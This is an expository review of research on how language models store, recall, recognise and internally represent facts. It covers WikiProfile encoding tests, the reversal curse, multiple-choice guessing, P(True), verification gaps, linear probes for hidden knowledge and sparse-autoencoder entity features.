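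In one example, the model without reasoning gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With real reasoning or long filler, it gave the correct year, 2018. The real reasoning contained only a restatement of the question and a plan to search, with no useful facts. An answer one year off could become correct by luck, so the overall accuracy figures are better evidence than this case.

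The other mechanism is factual priming, in which the model writes down related facts that make the answer easier to recall. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. It still did better, though by less, when they removed every fact that mentioned the answer.

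Their example of priming is harder to interpret because it may involve inference as well as recall. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered wrongly without reasoning, but it correctly named Birendra after it was given a list of the other kings it had recalled. A model that knows the kings in order can find the tenth by counting.

Ordinary reasoning scored 27.9 and 56.9 per cent on slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, so filler alone seems to provide most of the benefit when the model gives a single answer. Filler never fully matched real reasoning when the model had more attempts, and the evidence for priming is stronger in that setting.

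Priming can also mislead a model when the facts it recalls in its reasoning are false. On the SimpleQA questions, 41.4 per cent of final answers were correct when all the facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4 per cent when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because models tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained between answers to the same question.

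Whether a model fails to recall a fact "even with thinking" also depends on how it thinks. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they can when recalling facts, and that reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. Models may therefore be able to recall some of the 11 to 12 per cent without any facts being added to their weights.

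### Can the left context give the answer away?

The left context has a median length of 100 words, so it could reveal the answer, as the hint about Columbus did. The test would then overstate how much the model has stored.

The filter for easy guesses reduces this risk but relies on Gemini's judgement. Its instructions include an example of a suitable fact: a stadium in Athens, abandoned in late antiquity and later refurbished, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of the first modern Olympics. A model that had stored only the fact that Athens hosted those games could complete this sentence. Forbidding thinking doesn't prevent this inference, because a model can make simple inferences without writing them down.

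The name "Bobby Paterson" would be much harder to infer, and the results for small models suggest that most answers are not obvious from the text. Gemma 3 1B passed at least one encoding task for only 14.3 per cent of facts. Stronger models are better at guessing, so these results don't establish how many of their successes are guesses. Running the same tasks on events after a model's training cutoff would give a direct estimate, since the model could pass only by inference or luck.

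Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, ran a related control with a much smaller hint. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. In 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers had at least two tokens. But the first token also gives information about the answer, so someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" can guess Paris.

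To separate recall from guessing, the researchers paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as two cities. They gave the model each question twice, once with the first token of its correct answer and once with the first token of its partner's answer. They chose pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities, and used only questions for which the correct first token was not among those the model found likely.

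Llama 3.1 8B changed its original answer 74 per cent of the time after the correct token and 78 per cent after the wrong one, so it usually followed either hint. However, the four models tested continued more confidently from the correct token in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. Those rates would result if the models recognised the correct token for between a fifth and a third of the questions and had no preference on the rest. Hints therefore seem to help partly by drawing out what the model has stored and partly by supplying information, and a 100-word left context could do both.

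Sok and colleagues add that, of the questions Llama 3.1 8B got right with the hint, it could also answer 77 per cent in at least one of 16 attempts with written reasoning. They wrongly describe this as the criterion that Calderon and colleagues use for encoding. The WikiProfile encoding tasks forbid reasoning, and a model that reasons could infer an answer it hasn't stored.

### Wikipedia and less familiar text

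Wikipedia is convenient for this test because developers very probably train on it and the researchers need the original passage to recreate the conditions of training. Both reasons also make it unrepresentative of other text. The facts come from the opening summaries of pages, and the "rare" ones are rare only by Wikipedia's standards. Models have probably stored a much smaller share of the facts in a local archive or an obscure technical manual. Calderon and colleagues say their findings may not apply to other text.

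The benchmark also includes some recent facts, such as which museum received a fossil on loan in December 2024. A model whose training data ended earlier can't have stored this, so some encoding failures may result from the training cutoff rather than the model's capacity.

This problem affects the comparison between encoding and recall less than it affects the encoding rate, because both tests use the same facts. Still, the 95 to 98 per cent figure doesn't show that a model has stored most of the facts its users will ask about.

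### A lenient test beside a strict one

A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. These rules would produce a gap between encoding and knowing even if the left context made no difference. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly on every attempt, with or without the context. It would get at least five of eight answers right, and so pass a given task or question, about 59 per cent of the time. It would then appear to encode about 84 per cent of facts and know about 12 per cent.

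The effect is largest for facts near the threshold and almost disappears for a model that is right 90 per cent of the time. Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold as high as 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be correct, and frontier models still encoded nearly all the facts. The models' successes with the left context are therefore mostly reliable, and chance near the threshold can't explain the whole gap.

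The difference in direction matters more. The answer is the object in both encoding tasks, but it is the subject in two of the four questions (the reverse questions). Of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded, it passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent and all four questions for about 65 per cent. Dropping the reverse questions would roughly halve the share of encoded facts that it fails to recall directly, from about 35 to 17 per cent.

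Calderon and colleagues left out reverse encoding tasks because the left context often contains the answer, so a model that passes an encoding task has shown only that it can get from the subject to the object. If it fails only the reverse questions, it may never have stored a link from the object to the subject, in which case "recall failure" is the wrong name for the problem. Calderon and colleagues can reply that someone who knows a fact should be able to use it in both directions, and that models often recognise the answers to reverse questions when they see them.

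The remaining 17 per cent is better evidence of facts that GPT-5 has stored but can't recall, although a fact still counts as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, and as recalled only if it answers both of two questions correctly. WikiProfile allows a fairer comparison, because the encoding task that ends in a question is essentially one of the direct questions with the left context placed before it. Comparing a model's grades on the two would isolate the effect of the context.

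## Recognising an answer and producing it

A model that can't name the band Bobby Paterson formed may still pick Love and Money from a list of four. Whether it counts as knowing the answer depends on the criterion. It fails at recall, which requires it to produce the answer itself, but passes at recognition, which requires it only to pick out, rank first or confirm the answer when shown it. Recognition also differs from encoding as WikiProfile measures it, because the encoding tasks never show the answer.

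### Three tests of recognition

In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the question with several options and replies with a letter.

In a ranking test, the model sees only the question. The tester calculates the probability the model gives each candidate answer, and the model passes if the correct one comes first. The result depends on the candidates. The model that preferred "BMW" to "Volvo" as the maker of the B58 would fail if the list included BMW, but could pass if the other companies were less likely. Wording also affects the result, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer but have different probabilities. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that one model's probabilities for candidate answers were a poor guide to how often it was right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know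 What They Know*, got much better results from large models by showing them the options labelled with letters, so that each answer was a single token.

Kadavath and colleagues also introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to a proposed answer being correct. The prompt contains the question and one proposed answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Gekhman and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities of the two letters alone:

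P(True) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.2, with the rest on other tokens, P(True) is 0.75.

Developers can use P(True) to have a model check its own answers. In experiments by Kadavath and colleagues, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general. But without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to stay near 0.5. Models also judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible. Judgments improved when the model was shown five of its answers before being asked about one of them, mainly on questions with short answers.

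### Tip of the tongue and feeling of knowing

Psychologists have long studied similar gaps in human memory. In a tip-of-the-tongue state, a person is confident that they know a word but can't produce it. A feeling of knowing is a person's prediction that they would recognise an answer they can't recall.

Calderon and colleagues compare the tip-of-the-tongue state to a model's failure to recall a fact it has encoded, because in both cases further thinking often brings out the answer. They compare the feeling of knowing to cases where a model can answer a reverse question only as multiple choice. They don't claim that models remember as people do.

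The comparison is also incomplete because both human states include a judgement about one's own memory, whereas WikiProfile records only answers. A model that confidently names the guitarist as the bassist shows no sign of struggling to recall a name. To test for a feeling of knowing, researchers would have to ask the model, after it failed to recall an answer, whether it expected to recognise the answer, and then compare that prediction with its multiple-choice result.

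### The reversal curse

Reverse questions provide the best-known evidence of a gap between recall and recognition. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, each paraphrased 30 ways, then gave it descriptions and asked for the names. The model named the right person 96.7 per cent of the time when the training sentences had put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), but never when they had put the name first.

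GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people, correctly naming the parents of famous people 79 per cent of the time. Berglund and colleagues then took the pairs it had got right and asked for the child of each parent. GPT-4 named the child at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of these pairs. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could explain some of the failures, but Llama models without such training were also much worse at naming the child than the parent.

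The fine-tuned GPT-3 models also failed a recognition test. Given a description, they assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) got a different result with multiple-choice questions. They trained six chatbots on the same kind of data and asked them to choose the name that matched a description. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

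| Order in the training sentences | Produces the name | Picks the name from four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |

The chatbots that had learned the description first could produce the name about nine times in ten, but when picking it from four options, they did little or no better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Recognition is therefore not just an easier version of recall.

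To find out why, Lin and colleagues had four of the models write down a relevant fact before choosing. In 71 to 97 per cent of cases, the fact began with a name. Starting from a name helped only if training had put names first, because a model could then take each name from the options, recall that person's description and look for a match. One model trained with descriptions first asserted that Xavier Pendleton composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although the correct answer, Uriah Hawthorne, was also on the list.

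A model may therefore be able to answer a multiple-choice reverse question by answering a direct question about each of the four options. This affects how to interpret the results from WikiProfile, where GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 per cent of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74 per cent. As multiple choice, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the reverse link would struggle in either format, and conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall. But a model could also see "Love and Money" among the options and recall that Paterson was one of the people who formed the band, without having any link from Paterson to the band.

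When GPT-5 had no options to choose from, thinking narrowed its gap from 9 points to 2. This is better evidence that the model could reach the answers, although it may have reached some by listing likely bands and checking each one.

The size of the problem also depends on the training method. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly improved performance on reverse tasks by also training on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 per cent accuracy on one reverse task where Llama scored zero.

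### Guessing and elimination

Multiple-choice scores include some luck. If a model's eight answers to a four-option WikiProfile question were independent random picks, the chance of at least five correct answers, enough to pass, would be:

Σ C(8, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.027, for k from 5 to 8

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the eight answers are correct. Random picking would therefore pass about 2.7 per cent of questions.

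Models seldom guess this randomly. Calderon and colleagues shuffled the options so that the correct answer appeared in each position twice, so a model that always chose "A" would get two out of eight right and fail. Shuffling doesn't help against a model that always chooses the most familiar name, which gives the same answer eight times and passes whenever that name is right. Asking the question in two wordings doesn't help either if the options stay the same, as they do in the published example.

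A model can also rule out weak options. In that example, the question is which band Bobby Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again, and the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. The wording of the question rules out Friends Again. A model that knows who founded Deacon Blue can rule that out too, which leaves two options even if the model knows nothing about Paterson.

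| Options left | Passes with independent guesses | Passes if it repeats one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% | 25% |
| 3 | 8.8% | 33% |
| 2 | 36.3% | 50% |

Testers can correct a multiple-choice score for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 70 per cent implies that it knows 60 per cent of the answers. If the model can usually rule out two options before guessing, the same score implies that it knows only about 40 per cent. Testers rarely know how many options the model has ruled out.

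Another approach is to change the options. Kadavath and colleagues point out that a model can do well at multiple choice by comparing the options, without judging whether any of them is true. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell substantially. Some of the drop came from a bias against choosing that phrase, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the model had relied on comparison.

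*Evaluating the Knowledge Dependency of Questions* (2022) scores questions rather than models. It takes the models that get a question wrong and calculates what share of them get it right once the prompt states the relevant fact. If six out of ten models fail and five of those six succeed when given the fact, the question scores 5/6, or 0.83. A high score shows that the fact helps models that lacked the answer, but the score leaves out the four models that were right from the start, which may have guessed.

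Open questions can also be answered correctly by guessing. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of naming a composite number (one that isn't prime) between 1 and 100. A program that picked whole numbers from that range at random would be right about three times in four.

### Lost answers after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can lower a model's score on recall while leaving recognition almost unchanged. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions, then tested it on a set of TriviaQA facts in both open and multiple-choice formats. Exact-match accuracy on the open questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 per cent, but multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. The first token of the correct answer also stayed among the model's most probable tokens.

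Much of the loss came from how the model worded its answers. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly before fine-tuning but not after. In 77.3 per cent of these cases, the new answer had the wrong format or was too long. One answer began correctly and then continued into an explanation. A judge that scored answers by meaning would probably have accepted many of them. When the researchers put four solved examples in the prompt, the model again answered 90 per cent of the 300 questions correctly.

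Four examples can't supply the answers to 270 other questions, so the model had retained most of these facts. The study is weaker evidence that models can still recognise answers they can no longer recall, because in many cases the model may still have been recalling the answer. Its training also consisted of four-option questions, which gave it practice at recognising answers. Multiple-choice scores sometimes fell, too. After the same training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped from 64.8 to 49.0 per cent.

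The researchers reduced the loss of accuracy by penalising the model during fine-tuning when its predictions on Wikipedia text moved away from the original model's, much as Kaplan and colleagues did with self-distillation. On the full TriviaQA test, Llama scored 65.0 per cent before fine-tuning, 44.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.6 after fine-tuning with the penalty. The researchers had removed passages containing the test answers from the Wikipedia text, so the model is unlikely to have learned those answers from it.

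### The generation–verification gap

A model has a "generation–verification gap" when it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, traced how this gap develops for facts. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example, that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one and to reject a wrong one. The verification score is the average accuracy on the last two tasks, so a model that always says yes scores 50 per cent.

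All the models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. When the researchers continued training the models on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, but verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

They then replaced the answers in the training data with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answers but still confirmed the old ones. A "yes" may therefore mean only that the model has seen a pairing before, not that it treats the answer as current. However, confirming the old answer was not necessarily an error, since a disease can have two cures and nothing in the training data indicated that the old one had stopped working.

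A test on the weekly American song chart avoids this problem, because each question is about which song held a given rank in a given week. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. They may have accepted both the neighbouring week's song and the correct one, or they may have been unsure of the date.

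Asking a model to check an answer can still be more useful than asking it for one. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the correct score 50 per cent of the time, confirmed it 80 per cent of the time and rejected a wrong score 88 per cent of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it will accept only the correct score in 70 per cent of cases (0.80 × 0.88) and only the wrong one in 2.4 per cent. It will accept both in about 10 per cent and neither in the rest.

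These figures also show why a verification test needs wrong answers as well as right ones. More reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, so a test that used only correct statements would have scored this as an improvement.

### Choosing a criterion

The main argument for testing recall is that people usually ask questions because they don't know the answer, so a model's ability to pick it from a list doesn't help them. Most open questions are also harder to guess than four-option ones. One objection is that recall tests measure more than memory, as the fine-tuned Llama's long answers show, but better grading and a few solved examples remove much of this problem. Defenders of recall can add that a user who gets a refusal or a muddled reply hasn't received the fact, even if the model has stored it.

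Defenders of recognition tests argue that a model that reliably picks the right answer from plausible alternatives must have learned something relevant, which a recall test would miss. But it may have learned only who founded Deacon Blue, or which cure once appeared in the training data. Testers can partly address this by choosing harder alternatives, adding outdated answers and requiring the model to reject wrong ones. They can't easily stop a model from working forwards from the options. Even with these changes, a multiple-choice test would wrongly class as unknown the facts that Lin and colleagues' chatbots could produce but not pick out.

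Recall better predicts what a user will receive in reply to an open question. Recognition is more useful to a developer deciding whether different prompts or further training might recover an answer. If a model can recognise an answer but not produce it, a few solved examples or more reasoning before it answers are worth trying before adding the fact to its training data. But some users propose an answer themselves, for example by asking whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. A verification test better predicts what these users will receive, because it measures how well the model confirms right answers and rejects wrong ones.

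## Knowledge read from internal states

Recall and recognition tests are both based on a model's output. Researchers who have a model's weights can also check whether the numbers it computes while producing that output differ between right and wrong answers. Sometimes these numbers differ even when the model neither produces the right answer nor confirms it.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, often several thousand, called a hidden state. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state of an answer's last token can reflect the question and the whole answer.

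A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number h by a weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability p:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

To train a probe, researchers collect answers labelled right or wrong, run the model over each and record the hidden state. They adjust the w's and b until p is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model's own weights stay the same. They usually train one probe per layer, keep the one that works best on a separate set of questions, and test it on new questions.

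What a probe learns depends on its training examples. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues warn against two common ways of choosing them. If researchers invent the wrong answers, the model will find most of them improbable, and the probe may learn only to detect improbable answers. If researchers use whatever answers the model generates, the right ones will come mostly from questions it knows and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe may then learn to recognise known questions, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same question.

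They therefore trained on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. For each question, they used that correct answer and a wrong one, sampled at a temperature of 2 to make errors more likely. They didn't test whether the other two choices would have worked less well.

### Knowledge as ranking

*Inside-Out* defines knowledge by how well a scorer ranks answers. A scorer is any procedure that uses the model to give each candidate answer a number. For one question, the degree of knowledge K is the share of pairs, each made of a correct and an incorrect answer, in which the correct one scores higher:

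K = (pairs ranked correctly) / (all pairs)

A stricter version, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

K resembles AUROC but compares only answers to the same question. A probe that detected only whether a question was known could have a high AUROC across a mixed set. But its K would be zero, because it would give all the answers to a question the same score, and ties don't count.

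An external scorer may use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length (its nth root, for an answer of n tokens), and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. An internal scorer may also use hidden states, and they used a linear probe. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal scorer has a higher average K than every external scorer, by a margin large enough to rule out chance.

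### The Volvo B58

The question about the maker of the Volvo B58 shows how the four scorers can differ. The table gives Gemma 2 9B's scores for six candidate answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
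| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 8/8 = 1 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight correct-incorrect pairs. Plain probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the wrong answers (all but "BMW") and "Volvo Buses" above none, so it orders three of the eight pairs correctly. P(True) does better but can't separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group". The probe orders all eight pairs correctly. Gemma never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 samples, although it did produce "Volvo".

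By this definition Gemma knows the answer perfectly, but one perfect ranking is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The probe gives every candidate less than 0.5, so a cutoff at 0.5 would reject both correct answers. "Volvo" also scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". A program that ranked answers sharing a word with the question above the rest would also have scored 1. The case for hidden knowledge therefore depends on the averages.

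### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, covering spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For every question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 sampled ones. The reference answer was missing from these for 64 per cent of questions, so they added it.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external scorer in all 12 combinations of model and relation. The average gap was 40 per cent in relative terms, for example a K of 0.70 against 0.50. It ranged from 14 per cent for Llama to 57 per cent for Gemma. P(True) was the best external scorer every time, and it largely accounts for Llama's small gap, since the probe led the other two scorers by much more.

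For 56 per cent of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2 per cent, or about one in eight of the questions with only wrong samples, when the count was limited to cases where no sample was correct in any wording and the reference answer had a probability below 0.01. The researchers attribute these cases to a limit on what models can generate. But they asked each question in only one wording, and a model that can't recall a fact in one context may still reproduce it in another.

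They also tried using the probe to choose an answer. The table shows average accuracy across the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most probable of 1,000 samples | 22.3% |
| Highest probe score among the samples | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Any correct answer among the samples | 44.3% |

The jump to 32.0 per cent can't be achieved in practice, because adding the reference answer requires already having it. Gemma, which had the largest gap in K, gained the least from the probe, going from 22.7 to 23.7 per cent. K counts every correctly ordered pair, wherever it falls in the ranking, but the chosen answer is right only if a correct one ranks first. A large gap in K can therefore make little difference to a user.

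### What else a probe could learn

A probe learns from examples labeled by people or other models, so it might pick up something other than the model's knowledge. For instance, it could learn that certain record companies are usually the right answer, or that some strings look more like an author's name than others.

Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by removing training questions that overlapped with the test and by using mostly the model's own guesses, which tend to be plausible, as the wrong candidates. They also argue that a probe can reject a false statement by detecting that the model is uncertain, without any sign of the right answer, but that ranking all the candidates for one question this way is much harder. These are good precautions, but they don't show how much of the ranking a probe could achieve from the answers alone.

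Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured this directly in a different task. They gave small models a set of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. The false conclusions differed from the true ones by a single change of meaning. On the smallest model, a probe scored an AUROC of 0.96 with the premises in the prompt and 0.82 without them, so much of its success came from the conclusion alone. For example, a negated sentence was easy to spot without the premises. When the false conclusion instead used the same words but swapped who did what, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them, so it was detecting some real reasoning as well as plausibility.

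The equivalent control for *Inside-Out* would be a probe given each answer without its question. If that probe ranked the candidate answers nearly as well as the original one, *Inside-Out* would provide little evidence of hidden knowledge.

A classifier with no access to the model is another useful control, as it was for SelfAware. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tests whether models can match names written in different scripts. There, such a classifier identified pairs of names belonging to the same person at least as well as a probe did, so the probe's success couldn't show that the model had knowledge of these people that it failed to use.

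Surface features caused a similar problem when Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than probes did, because the models often failed by writing fragments. This problem matters less for *Inside-Out*, where almost every candidate is a short name.

### Whether the knowledge is hidden

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal scorer to beat every possible external one, but Gekhman and colleagues tried only three, which can't rule out a better one. The comparison also favours the internal scorer, a probe trained on 2,000 labelled questions, because the external scorers had no such training. Training a combination of the three external scores on the same labels would be a fairer test. The researchers didn't search for the best internal scorer either, so the true gap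 could be larger or smaller than 40 per cent.

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what other studies call hidden knowledge is already in a model's output probabilities. Their smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 of their logic questions. Half of the correct answers were "NO", so its accuracy was exactly 50 per cent, no better than guessing. It always answered "YES" because its score for "YES" never fell below its score for "NO", but the margin between the two scores was usually larger when "YES" was correct.

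They corrected this by moving the threshold. Using 29 of the 30 logical structures in the test, they found the margin above which answering "YES" worked best, then applied it to the remaining structure. This raised accuracy to 81.0 per cent without using hidden states. Putting four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly by shifting the margins so that about half fell below zero.

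| Model | Accuracy of written answers | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy with a new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 92.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 94.2% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one because it wrote neither "YES" nor "NO" in 113 of its 1,200 replies.

Whether the smallest model's verdict was "hidden" depends on what an observer can see. An observer learns nothing about which conclusions are valid from the model's replies alone, but can recover most of the verdict from its output probabilities and a little more with a probe. *Inside-Out* defines token probabilities as external, so only what the probe adds would count as hidden.

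For the same reason, a badly placed threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*. P(True) is a margin of the same kind, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Moving a threshold changes which answers the model accepts but not their order, and K depends only on order. The results do conflict on the size of the probe's lead over the margin. It was only about 0.01 for the logic questions at 8 billion parameters, while *Inside-Out* found sizeable gaps in models of similar size.

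The difference may come from the tasks. In the logic test, the prompt contains everything the model needs, whereas the trivia questions require it to recall a fact from its weights. The probe also added more on a version of the logic test that was harder for the models. When the smallest model had to track two or three moves on a grid, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70. With four to six moves, both fell close to chance (0.54 and 0.58), which suggests that the model hadn't worked out the answer at all. Villuri and colleagues didn't test factual recall with these controls, so their results narrow the claim about hidden knowledge without refuting it.

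### Names the model fails to produce

Gekhman and colleagues chose their extreme cases because the probe succeeded on them, so these cases can't show what hidden states usually contain when recall fails. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, started from recall failures instead. He gave three small models descriptions of 200 everyday objects and asked for their names. He then compared the objects each model named correctly with those it couldn't name but could match to the right description (65 for Qwen2 0.5B, 33 for SmolLM2 1.7B and 39 for Phi-3-mini).

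One measure compared the model's hidden state after a description of an object with its hidden states for the object's name and ten other names. In the middle layers, the correct name usually ranked near the top. Among objects paired for similar difficulty, scores were not significantly lower for those the model had failed to name.

The other measure was activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Copying the states from a description of an object into a prompt with no useful description made the object's name more probable. The increase was about five to twelve times smaller for objects the model had failed to name. Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that information about the name is reduced in these cases, but not absent.

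The support for this is uneven. Copying the states of every word in a description comes close to copying the description itself, so some increase was almost guaranteed. Copying a single state from halfway through the model had very little effect, and a third method, which inserts the state into another prompt and reads the model's next word, performed close to chance. The samples are also small, and AI agents wrote the descriptions and ran the analyses. The similarity measure could partly reflect the kind of object rather than its name, since a state that only identifies a kitchen tool would still rank "whisk" above most unrelated names. Cárdenas Piepereit does not claim that the models know the names.

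### Signals of a familiar name

Hidden states may also show whether a model recognises the person or thing a question is about, before it answers. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They left out the cases in between.

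They searched the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild each hidden state by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. These patterns, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Across all four types, some features were active mostly on known entities and others mostly on unknown ones. The strongest "unknown" feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", while the corresponding "known" feature responded to the real names.

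The researchers then steered the chat version of the model by adding a large multiple of a feature to its hidden states. Adding the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost every question about unknown entities, and even a question about a famous player. Adding the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer questions about. Steering with the "unknown" feature also weakened the parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity forward to the answer. The researchers concluded that the model has a mechanism for recognising entities and that chat training had put it to use in determining when the model declines.

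In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the main effects but dispute what they show. On 800 entities, the "known" feature separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.87 and the "unknown" feature with 0.75. With steering, the model declined 79 per cent of questions, up from 33 per cent. But steering pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. When Che and Li set the "unknown" feature to a value near the top of its normal range, the share of questions the model declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

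They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from the unknown-entity question to the known-entity question. If the model relied on that feature, it should then have been about as likely to decline the known-entity question as the unknown-entity one. Copying the "unknown" feature closed about 12 per cent of the gap in the likelihood of declining, and copying the "known" feature closed about 5 per cent. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

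Another test used different names for the same entity. The model's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher when the question used an entity's common name, such as the game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, instead of a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole hidden state from the common-name prompt to the rare-name prompt recovered almost all of this gain, but copying only the value of the "known" feature recovered none. The hidden state evidently contains what the model needs to recall the facts, but this feature doesn't.

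Che and Li don't rule out that models use some other signal of familiarity. In Llama 3.1 8B, they used the average difference between hidden states for known and unknown entities to define a direction. Copying an entity's position along this direction reproduced 89 per cent of the natural difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing the direction eliminated only 7 per cent of it. Other parts of the model may hold the same information and compensate for the removal. In Gemma the pattern was reversed, with copying reproducing 27 per cent of the difference and removal eliminating 61 per cent.

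*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) gives a clearer example of a signal that a model contains but doesn't act on. One direction in the hidden states perfectly separated real countries from invented ones such as Norlandia. Yet this direction made refusal words less likely, and removing it barely changed the model's prediction.

A developer can still use such a signal to flag doubtful questions, whether or not the model uses it. For that purpose, accuracy matters more than mechanism, but the "unknown" feature makes many mistakes. It also sorts entities rather than facts, and a model can recognise Volvo without knowing who made the B58. Ferrando and colleagues therefore looked for a separate feature that predicts errors on particular questions. The best one they found in an earlier Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary text, this feature was most active in sentences about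 things nobody had disclosed or discovered, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

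## Philosophical accounts of knowing applied to language models

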